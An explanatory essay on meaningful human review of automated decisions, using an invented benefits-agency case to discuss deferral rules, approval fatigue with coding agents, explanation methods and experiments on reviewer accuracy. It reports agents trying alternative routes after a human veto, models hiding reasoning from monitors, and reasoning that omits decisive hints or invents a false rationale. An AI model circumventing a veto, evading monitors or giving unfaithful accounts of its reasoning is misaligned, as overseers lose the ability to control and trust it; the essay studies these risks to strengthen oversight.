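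The agency could also choose cases by their stakes. Suppose a wrongful suspension would cost one family €10,000 because they would lose their home, and the model's proposal has a 5% chance of being wrong. The expected loss is €500. An ordinary €2,000 case with a 20% chance of error has an expected loss of €400, so a human should review the family's file first, even though the model's proposal is less likely to be wrong. But the agency has to know the stakes, and its records may list the children but not the landlord's eviction notice.

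If the agency opens only 2,000 files but stops the other 8,000 payments too, those 8,000 suspensions are solely automated. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) lists this among five complications for Article 22 of the GDPR. A process can have adequate human input in general and still automate the decisions about some people. The agency would need a law authorising those decisions, with safeguards. If it instead kept paying until a caseworker was free, it would overpay 7,600 people by about €2.3 million a month in total.

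Hiring more caseworkers would be cheaper. If they did equally well on the remaining 8,000 files, reviewing those would cost €80,000 and bring a net gain of €286,000. Routing is a good way to decide which files to read first, but it doesn't justify reading so few here.

### How a system learns to defer

The simplest routing rule sends a case to a person when the model's confidence falls below a set level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that this ignores who receives the case. Their example is a model that detects melanoma and is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should make the prediction despite its doubts. They proposed "learning to defer", in which the system passes on a case when:

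*expected loss if the software decides > expected loss if the human decides + cost of the review*

Two kinds of suspension at the benefits agency might each have a 5% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of €100 if left to the software. In cases that depend on whose wage is on the record, if caseworkers catch 90% of errors and veto 5% of correct suspensions, sending them a case reduces the expected loss to about €34, including the €10 review. In cases that depend on irregular self-employed earnings, if they catch only 10% of errors and veto 20% of correct suspensions, review raises the expected loss to €157. A confidence threshold would treat both kinds of case alike, whereas learned deferral would send caseworkers only the wage cases.

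Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system. At the agency, their method would work like this:

1. Staff collect past cases, each with the data the model saw, the caseworker's answer and the correct answer.
2. Developers add "defer" to the model's possible answers, alongside "suspend" and "keep paying".
3. Training rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high score. Where the caseworker was also correct, it rewards a high score for "defer" as well.
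4. In use, the software passes on a new case if "defer" scores at least as high as the other answers.

Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution to this training problem defers exactly when the human is at least as likely to be right as the model. This result treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they also give a version that counts some as worse than others, which the agency would need.

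Training the model and the deferral rule together lets training focus the model on cases that people handle badly. In one test, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who could recognise five of ten kinds of image. With 2,000 training images, their system and the expert together were right 70% of the time. A system that trained separate models of the task and the expert, then compared their confidence, reached 62%.

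Step 1 is hard because the agency knows the correct answer only for cases that someone investigated, and few of those will be suspensions that everyone accepted. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical paper, still does not analyse missing answers, changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. Most of the evidence also comes from simulated people. Madras and colleagues, for instance, trained a second model to act as the human decision-maker and gave it information that the first model lacked.

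Deferral can also affect groups differently. Madras and colleagues made their simulated decision-maker unreliable about younger defendants, and the system learned to send it fewer of their cases. Mozannar and Sontag tested software that flags offensive tweets. They measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system chose between the model and the expert by comparing confidence, the gap rose to 0.449. Their own method did not do significantly better. Because a fair model and fair caseworkers don't guarantee a fair result, an agency has to measure error rates by group for the whole process.

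### When the reviewer's accuracy changes

The early methods assume that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same throughout the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less when accuracy drops. It outperformed standard deferral in simulations, but it needs feedback fairly soon on whether the expert was correct, and a benefits agency may not find out until an appeal months later.

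Which cases go to a human can also depend on the length of the queue. The rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected loss from accepting the software's answer with the loss from deferring the case, including the delay to later cases. The threshold for review therefore changes with the backlog. This makes good use of scarce staff, but at the agency, two claimants with identical files could be treated differently because one came up on a busy Monday, which would be hard to defend on appeal.

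Saketos and colleagues also address the problem of missing feedback. Their system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If it becomes overconfident about one kind of case, it stops sending those cases to experts and never receives the evidence that would correct it. They therefore make the system assume the lowest accuracy that the evidence plausibly allows, so that it keeps deferring until it has enough reviews. Their method treats experts as always right, but caseworkers make mistakes.

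Routing can change how well people judge the cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found that three deferral methods tended to send people too many cases from whichever class was rare in the training data. They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but 62% when 90% were. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong answer, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

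The participants were not trained specialists, and galaxies are very different from wage records. Still, the agency's uncertain cases have an error rate of 30%, against 10% for the full list, and caseworkers who expect one error in ten may start to doubt a series of justified vetoes. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the selection may be uneven. The agency should also measure the catch rate again after it changes the routing.

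### Confident errors and unseen rejections

Routing by confidence works only if the model's confidence helps predict its errors. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 95% of the proposals it rates as 95% certain are correct. If the agency's confidence scores were unrelated to its errors, the 2,000 least certain cases would contain only about 200 errors, and the caseworkers would catch 120, fewer than they would by looking quickly at every case.

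Even a fairly good score leaves 400 errors in the confident group, probably including some of the misfiled wages. If confidence alone decided which files went to caseworkers, they would never see the files in that group, and the agency might take the lack of vetoes there as evidence that the group was safe.

The agency can estimate how many errors it is missing by reviewing a random sample of files from the confident group. Suppose caseworkers spend 40 of their 400 hours on 200 of these files. They can expect to catch six of the ten errors the sample is likely to contain, while giving up perhaps 36 catches among the uncertain cases. Six catches at a 60% catch rate imply about 400 errors in the whole group, although one month's sample is small enough that the true figure could be from roughly 200 to 850. A year of samples would narrow that range to between about 300 and 500.

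The agency can also send cases to a caseworker for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a name on the wage record that doesn't match the claimant's. Strydom argues in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision* (2026) that a stopping point is worth little if the tool controls it, because then "the thing being supervised decides when supervision begins."

Strydom gives the example of software that screens callers for a New Zealand law firm. A caller was dismissed from their job 80 days ago, and the software classifies the case as outside the firm's criteria. No lawyer hears about it, and ten days later the usual period for raising a grievance runs out. Strydom recommends sending every declined enquiry to a person and weighting audits towards rejections, since a lawyer can still correct a mistake about a client the software accepted.

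Employers create the same problem when software cuts 1,000 applications to 100 and a recruiter reads only the shortlist. Even a careful, independent recruiter cannot bring back any of the other 900. Binns and Veale warn that automation early in a process can rule out an outcome before a human is involved, and that focusing on the final step can hide this. In a 2022 review of their article for Jotwell, an online legal journal, Hildebrandt considers the focus on the final decision perhaps the most significant of their five complications. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed the gap by treating some scores as decisions, but designers shouldn't wait for a court to rule on which stage counts as the decision. At each stage where people can drop out, someone should read a sample of those who did. At the benefits agency, that includes applicants whose online claim closed automatically because they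 left a field blank.

### AI agents that take many steps

An AI agent makes the choice harder because one case can involve many decisions. Suppose the agency's agent takes ten actions per case, among them reading wage records, emailing the employer, updating the claimant's file and stopping the payment. Ten thousand cases would then involve 100,000 actions, and reviewers with 400 hours would have 14.4 seconds to approve each one.

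Programmers who use AI agents seem to approve the agents' requests out of habit. The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users approve out of habit. But in a test with dangerous commands, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to Hyrax, a software vendor whose blog relays Anthropic's figures. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

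Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which it used to justify making automatic approval the default on several plans in August 2026. A deployer would also want to compare how often people and the classifier block harmless commands. But independent work is consistent with the result. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve. Their comments suggested habituation more than well-founded trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

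Approval requests are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a person who approves a routine-looking installation script also approves whatever code it contains.

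Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use. The user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them. As people do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, an approval given out of fatigue counts as success, and agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

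Mitchell and colleagues present this training loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened. Their evidence for the loss of skill comes partly from self-reports and from studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it is weaker than the evidence that people stop reading permission requests. They also address the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but users may still adapt.

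Mitchell and colleagues' proposed remedies include limiting what an agent may do without approval, requiring explicit checks before consequential actions, and reviewing related work as a batch once it is finished. Anthropic's figures give some support to reviewing more work at once. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that users read plans carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

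Each approach has a cost. Limits set in advance need no attention at the time, but their authors have to foresee the trouble. Reviewing outcomes lets a person see how the actions fit together, but can't unsend an email. The agency should therefore choose by how far an action reaches and how easily staff can reverse it:

| Agent's action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read wage and address records | An advance limit gives access only to the claimant under review |
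| Email the employer | An advance limit allows a fixed template that doesn't mention benefits |
| Update the claimant's file | A caseworker reviews all changes to the file together, and can undo them before the payment run |
| Stop the payment | The case goes through the routing rules first, and a selected case needs a caseworker's approval |

A veto over an agent must also cover other routes to the same result. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. If a caseworker vetoes the suspension of a claimant's payments, the agent might record that the claimant has moved abroad, which would stop the payments anyway. The agency should enforce the veto in the payment system, so that it applies to any route the agent tries.

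## What the reviewer needs to have explained

A caseworker reviewing a proposed suspension has to ask what would show that the proposal is wrong. An explanation (information about why a system produced an output) helps the reviewer only if it helps answer that question.

I use one invented case to illustrate every method below. Ilse Brandt receives income support from the benefits agency. She moved house in April, and a warehouse reported a wage of €1,900 for May under her claimant number. The model gives her a score of 0.91, and the agency proposes a suspension for anyone who scores above 0.60. The wage actually belongs to J. Moreau, whose number differs from hers by one digit. The model reads the number and the amount on a wage record but not the name.

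### Information that changes the answer

If the agency's scores are well calibrated, 9% of proposals with a score of 0.91 are wrong. On the earlier figures, a veto is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds about 13%, so a caseworker who knew only the score should approve the suspension.

Now suppose the caseworker sees that the name on the wage record isn't Brandt's. Suppose also that, at this score, such a mismatch occurs in 40% of wrong suspensions and 2% of correct ones. The odds that the proposal is wrong become:

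*(9 ÷ 91) × (0.40 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 1.98, or a chance of about 66%*

A fact that is equally common in right and wrong proposals would leave the chance at 9%. For example, a red "high risk" label appears on every file in the list, so it doesn't help the caseworker judge this one.

Some useful information is the same for every case, so the agency can teach it in training and keep it on a reference sheet. This information includes the system's intended use, its known limits, its error rates for different groups and the inputs it lacks. Group error rates matter because an average can mislead. If 2,000 of the 10,000 proposals concern people with irregular earnings and 500 of those are wrong, the error rate is 25% for that group and about 6% for everyone else. A caseworker who has heard only that the model is right 90% of the time will trust it too much when a case involves irregular earnings.

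The rest is specific to the case: the evidence, the main factors behind the score, how uncertain the score is, and what would have changed it.

### What Colorado and the AI Act require

The Colorado General Assembly included a list of this kind in its definition of meaningful human review. The list covers the output's main factors, limitations and intended use, and the categories of inputs. The deployer doesn't have to reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets. Much of this information has to come from the developer, who must tell the deployer about known limitations and circumstances in which nobody should use the system. The developer must also report material updates within a reasonable time. Otherwise, caseworkers could keep checking for faults that an update has fixed and miss new ones it introduced.

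Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions for use, and Article 14(4) sets out what the overseer must be able to understand and do.

| What the reviewer needs | Colorado's definition | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Required | Required by Articles 13 and 14(4) |
| Error rates by group | Not named, but could count as a material limitation | Article 13, when appropriate |
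| Inputs used and lacking | Categories of inputs only | Article 13 covers input data when appropriate, but doesn't name missing inputs |
| The evidence itself | The reviewer must consider relevant, available primary evidence | Not named |
| Principal factors | Required | Article 13 covers information for explaining outputs, where applicable, and Article 14(4) requires that overseers can interpret them |
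| Uncertainty in this case | Not named | Article 13 covers the system's accuracy, not the single case |
| What would have changed the output | Not named | Not named |

The AI Act is stronger than Colorado's law on error rates but weaker on evidence. If an agency supplied only what the AI Act names, its caseworkers could understand the model well and still be unable to tell that the wage was Moreau's.

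The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which was later revised, includes an example that shows why the evidence matters. A landlord refuses to renew a lease because its software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The tenant's record lists breaches of the rental agreement but leaves out investigations that cleared the tenant of some of them. Checking the software would not help, because the software would still lack those findings, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's own evidence. In a variation, the record is accurate and the tenant has always paid in full and on time, so the reviewer suspects a malfunction and examines the software.

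Brandt's case doesn't fit either version neatly, because the model works as its developers intended and has every record it expects, but the wage record is false. Running the model again would produce 0.91 again until someone corrected that record.

A reviewer also needs to know where a record came from. Colorado's October draft required deployers to name their data sources to people who asked for more information after an adverse decision. Crenshaw objected that high-volume deployers might be unable to trace every source without exposing trade secrets or creating fraud and security risks. The objection concerned disclosure to the public, but if a deployer really can't trace a record to its source, its reviewers can't check the record there either.

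### Models that a reviewer can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of the explanation methods below by using a model that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model. The two must disagree in some cases, since otherwise the simpler model could replace the opaque one. The explanation is wrong in those cases, and the reader can't tell which they are.

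Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that the difference in accuracy is often insignificant when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts rearrest using only age, sex and number of previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that may use more than 130 factors. With so many factors, a typing error in one is hard to notice.

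A readable model for the benefits agency might be a scorecard:

- A wage above the limit last month adds 3 points.
- A second month above the limit adds 2 points.
- A change of address in the last 90 days adds 1 point.
- The software proposes a suspension at 4 points.

Brandt scores 4. The caseworker can see at once that Brandt would score 1 without the wage and 3 without the move, so the proposal depends on both. The scorecard also shows that moving house adds a point. Moving isn't a reason to lose income support, and somebody should have to defend that policy.

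A scorecard might still make more mistakes than the agency's current model, and Rudin accepts that good readable models can take more effort to build. Suppose it made 1,100 wrong proposals a month instead of 1,000. At the caseworkers' 60% catch rate, 440 wrongful suspensions would get through instead of 400. But if readability raised the catch rate above about 64%, fewer than 400 would get through. The next section looks at experiments on whether readability helps reviewers catch more mistakes.

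A reviewer can't tell from a model's weights whether the data for a case is bad. Nowak's aid model AllotNet is readable apart from a small learned correction. On three of four household surveys, its scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.80 with a standard measure of food consumption. On the fourth, where every income figure was an estimate filled in for missing data, the correlation was 0.29. The agreement is partly built in because food consumption is one of the model's inputs, and one survey is weak evidence. Still, the drop is a good reason to mark estimated values in a case file.

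### Shapley values

For an opaque model, the usual way to find the principal factors is to divide the score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, did this with a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing a payoff among the members of a team. The software "hides" an input by replacing it with values from other claimants and averaging the resulting scores. For Brandt, the two inputs that matter give four averages:

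| What the model knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither the wage nor the move | 0.05 |
| The wage only | 0.55 |
| The move only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.91 |

The contribution of an input depends on whether the model learns it first or second, so the method averages the two:

*Wage: ½ × (0.55 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.91 − 0.15) = 0.63*

*Move: ½ × (0.15 − 0.05) + ½ × (0.91 − 0.55) = 0.23*

The contributions add up to 0.86, the difference between 0.05 and 0.91. An exact calculation has to cover every combination of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so in practice the software usually estimates the answer or uses shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

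From these figures, the caseworker can see that the wage record should be checked first, which is useful with a forty-page file. But the figures would be the same if the wage were Brandt's, because the method divides the score among the inputs as recorded, whether or not they are correct. It also gives no share to anything the model never received, such as a letter explaining that a payment was exempt.

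The figures also depend on the comparison group. If the agency compared Brandt only with claimants who had also moved recently, the starting score would be 0.15. The wage would then account for the remaining 0.76, and the move would add nothing. Both calculations are correct, but a caseworker who saw only the second would not learn that moving house had affected the score. The screen should therefore state which comparison group was used.

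Technical changes can also alter the figures. Nowak cites a 2026 finding by Rabbi and colleagues that quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, can change the model's explanations without changing its accuracy. An agency that tests only accuracy after quantising a model could miss this.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They mainly had the affected person in mind, whose needs come in a later section, but reviewers can use it as well. The software looks for an altered case *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

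*λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

Here *f(x′)* is the model's score for the altered case, *y′* is the target score, and *d* measures how far the altered case is from the real one, *x*. A large λ forces the score close to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies, so that a €100 change in wages doesn't count for more than a change of address just because the number is bigger.

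The search might produce three answers for Brandt. Her score would have been 0.59 with a wage of €1,300, 0.53 if she hadn't moved, and 0.12 with no wage on record. All three are below the threshold of 0.60.

The smallest change may not be the most useful one for a reviewer. Nobody doubts that the warehouse paid somebody €1,900, but a wage record can belong to someone else, so the answer about having no wage gives the reviewer more to check than the answer about €1,300. The agency could generate these answers more simply by removing each record in turn and running the model again, which would show the caseworker which records the proposal needs.

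The answer about the move shows that the agency would not have proposed the suspension if the claimant hadn't moved, even though moving has no bearing on entitlement. This gives the caseworker a reason to report the model. The suspension may still be correct, since a claimant who really earned €1,900 might be over the limit wherever she lived. Like Shapley values, counterfactuals describe how the model responds to its inputs, so they can't show that an input is false or that an important circumstance is missing.

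### Similar cases and confidence scores

Example-based explanations show the reviewer past cases that resemble the new one. The software represents each case as a list of numbers and retrieves the cases whose lists are closest to the new one's. Suppose the five cases nearest to Brandt's all involve one month's wage and a recent move. Four of those claimants had started jobs, and in the fifth case, the employer had filed the wage under the wrong number. The fifth case shows the caseworker what kind of mistake to look for.

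That only works if somebody established what happened in the old cases. If the agency counts every unchallenged suspension as correct, the examples will include its past errors and make them look like precedents. The distance measure also matters, because a model that ignores names will treat Brandt's case as similar to one in which the name matched. The agency could have the software show the nearest past case with the opposite outcome to give the caseworker a comparison, but even then the examples can't establish which outcome is right for Brandt.

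A confidence score, even a well-calibrated one, should come with the number of past cases it is based on. If 180 of 2,000 audited proposals at about this score were wrong, the true error rate is probably between 8% and 10%. If the agency had audited only 20 and found two errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%.

The reviewer can't tell from the score whether Brandt is among the 9%. The score also won't fall just because a record is false, since the model treats Moreau's recorded wage as correct.

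### Written rationales from language models

A language model can turn all this into a paragraph. For Brandt, it might falsely write that she "has started regular warehouse work and moved closer to her new employer". Nothing in the file connects the move to the job, but the sentence is easy to follow and would probably reassure a busy caseworker.

When one model calculates the score and a language model then writes the explanation, the language model may have no more information about the calculation than the caseworker does. A language model that makes the proposal itself may write out its reasoning before answering. Several studies from 2025 tested whether such reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

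Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer can't infer that a rationale is faithful because it is long and looks careful.

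Hints of this kind are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem without them. The researchers asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the question in reverse. Models sometimes answered "yes" both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

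*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the textbook method of carrying the one.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) offer evidence on the other side in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. On tasks too hard to solve without writing out the steps, models could hide what they were doing from a monitor only with substantial help. This is a good reason to read an AI agent's notes on a long investigation. The finding is less reassuring about Brandt, because a model can go from one wage record to "suspend" without writing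 anything down.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. An agency can measure its own system by copying the hint experiment. It could take 500 proposals that involve a change of address, remove the change and run the system again. If 100 proposals disappear, the change of address was decisive in those cases. If only 30 of those 100 proposals mentioned it in their original rationales, the rationales left out a decisive factor 70% of the time.

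A rationale should therefore direct the caseworker to evidence they can inspect. Every factual sentence should link to the record that supports it, and the software should delete any sentence without a link. The sentence about Brandt's new job would have to link to the wage record, where the caseworker would see Moreau's name. The software would delete the claim that she moved closer to work, because no record supports it. A link doesn't prove that the model relied on the record, but this matters less to a reviewer than whether the record is right. A faithful account of how the model used Moreau's wage would still support the wrong decision. The system could still link only to records that favor suspension, so it should also have to list the strongest evidence against suspension.

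Staney reports a Colorado rule against AI assistance in a requested human review, and this rule may limit the use of such text. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft worded the rule as a ban on automated decision-making technology, which the statute defines to exclude tools a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. On that wording, a program that put Brandt's records in date order would probably be acceptable, but one that argued for suspending her probably wouldn't.

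### A one-page case file

A caseworker has about 12 minutes for each file, and a call to an employer could take half of that. The summary therefore has to fit on one page. This is the page for Brandt:

| Item | What the page shows | Why the caseworker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question to decide | Was Ilse Brandt's income above the limit in May? | It concerns her entitlement. "Is the score reasonable?" would invite the caseworker to defend the model |
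| Original wage record | €1,900 from the warehouse, filed under her number in the name of J. Moreau, with her own name printed alongside | It is the only item here that can reveal the false input |
| Ways to check | Phone numbers for the warehouse's payroll office and for Brandt | A call can settle whose wage it is |
| Evidence missing from the file | No payslip, no wage for a second month, and nobody has contacted Brandt | It stops the caseworker from treating a thin file as a complete one |
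| Inputs the model lacks | Names on wage records, exempt payments and reasons for moving | It tells the caseworker where their own knowledge can add something |
| Estimated values | None | A guess would otherwise look like a record |
| Known faults | Employers file some wages under the wrong number, and the model reads some back payments as salary | It gives the caseworker two specific errors to look for |
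| Principal factors | Wage 0.63 and move 0.23, compared with all claimants, each linked to its record | It shows which record to open first |
| Score without each record | 0.12 without the wage and 0.53 without the move, against a threshold of 0.60 | It shows that the proposal fails if either record is wrong |
| Uncertainty | Score of 0.91; 180 of 2,000 audited proposals at about this score were wrong | It discourages the caseworker from reading 0.91 as proof |

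The page has no written rationale because it already shows the records that a rationale would have to cite. Similar cases are one click away instead of on the page because four out of five would have pointed towards suspending Brandt.

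## Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

In most experiments, explanations either changed little or made people agree with the system more often, including when it was wrong. A better case file may therefore not raise the catch rate of the benefits agency's caseworkers above 60%.

An explanation that makes caseworkers agree with the system more often can raise their overall accuracy even though they catch fewer of its errors. Suppose the agency adds an explanation and the false veto rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the catch rate also falls, from 60% to 50%. Caseworkers then decide 93.2% of cases correctly instead of 91.5%, but 100 more people a month wrongly lose their income, and on the earlier figures the veto is worth €119,000 less. An experiment on explanations is therefore informative about oversight only if it separates the results for right and wrong advice.

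### The earlier experiments

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so copying it would not produce the best score. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation (highlighted words for the reviews, a short written argument for the LSAT).

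On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation, 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and LSAT questions). On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so they caught a smaller share of its errors. This did not happen on book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

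The readable scorecard described in the previous section would be worth its extra errors only if it raised the catch rate above about 64%. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives little reason to expect that. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

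People who saw a model's simple formula were better at guessing its predictions but no better at catching its mistakes. One test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before seeing the model.

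In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula had distracted people from the odd apartment. But the message appeared only where the model was badly wrong, so the experiment can't show how many false vetoes such warnings would cause. A readable model may still help the people who audit it, since the researchers used the formula to work out which apartments the model would get wrong.

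Clinicians also struggled to catch AI errors, even when they saw explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Half of those who received AI predictions also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some models, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. That model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia.

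Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps, and the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. The heatmaps therefore did not clearly help the clinicians catch errors, even when the highlighted area was the wrong part of the body.

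### Explanations that exposed the error

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found a task where explanations did help. They asked 731 crowd workers which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and for some participants it also drew the route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

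In small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong answers with the route as without it. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people shown the route caught more wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but worked no better than no explanation. A route that turned blue after it crossed a wall worked best, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

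In another of the five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. People accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate.

### Language models and professional reviewers

Three studies give results for both correct and wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used LSAT questions and explanations from a language model. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) added written explanations to advice from an AI that combines different types of data. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice. The table compares advice with and without a supporting citation. For the physicians, it counts correct advice only where their first answer was wrong, and wrong advice only where their first answer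 was right.

| Study | What the advice came with | Followed correct advice | Resisted or corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Language-model explanation | Rose from 62.5% to 89.2% | Rose from 27.5% to 47.5% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written explanation | Rose from 69.9% to 74.6% | No significant change (40.0% and 37.7%) |
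| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Supporting citation | Rose from 34% to 77% | Fell from 92% to 35% |

The LSAT study is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, although people still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected. People corrected 36.2% of the mistakes when experts wrote the explanations, and more when the language model wrote them. In the second study, explanations raised only agreement.

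The physicians' results are a warning for the benefits agency, because the previous section recommended linking every sentence of a rationale to a record. A wrong answer with a citation seems much more persuasive than one without. But the researchers did not assign citations at random. Three physicians rated whether each answer had support, so the wrong answers with support may have been harder to recognise.

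*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see what people looked at when an AI suggested changes to nurses' shifts. When the screen showed explanations, participants looked more at those and less at the shift plan. They welcomed the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions as before, and the study concluded that the explanations served as a "reassurance cue". A caseworker could similarly be reassured by the rationale for a decision and not check the wage record.

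Reviews of the medical literature also show mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

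### Two accounts of the mixed results

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Drawing the route through a maze does this, because following a route is much easier than finding one. Listing the factors that most influenced a system's answer usually doesn't, because the list describes how the system reached the answer without showing whether it is right.

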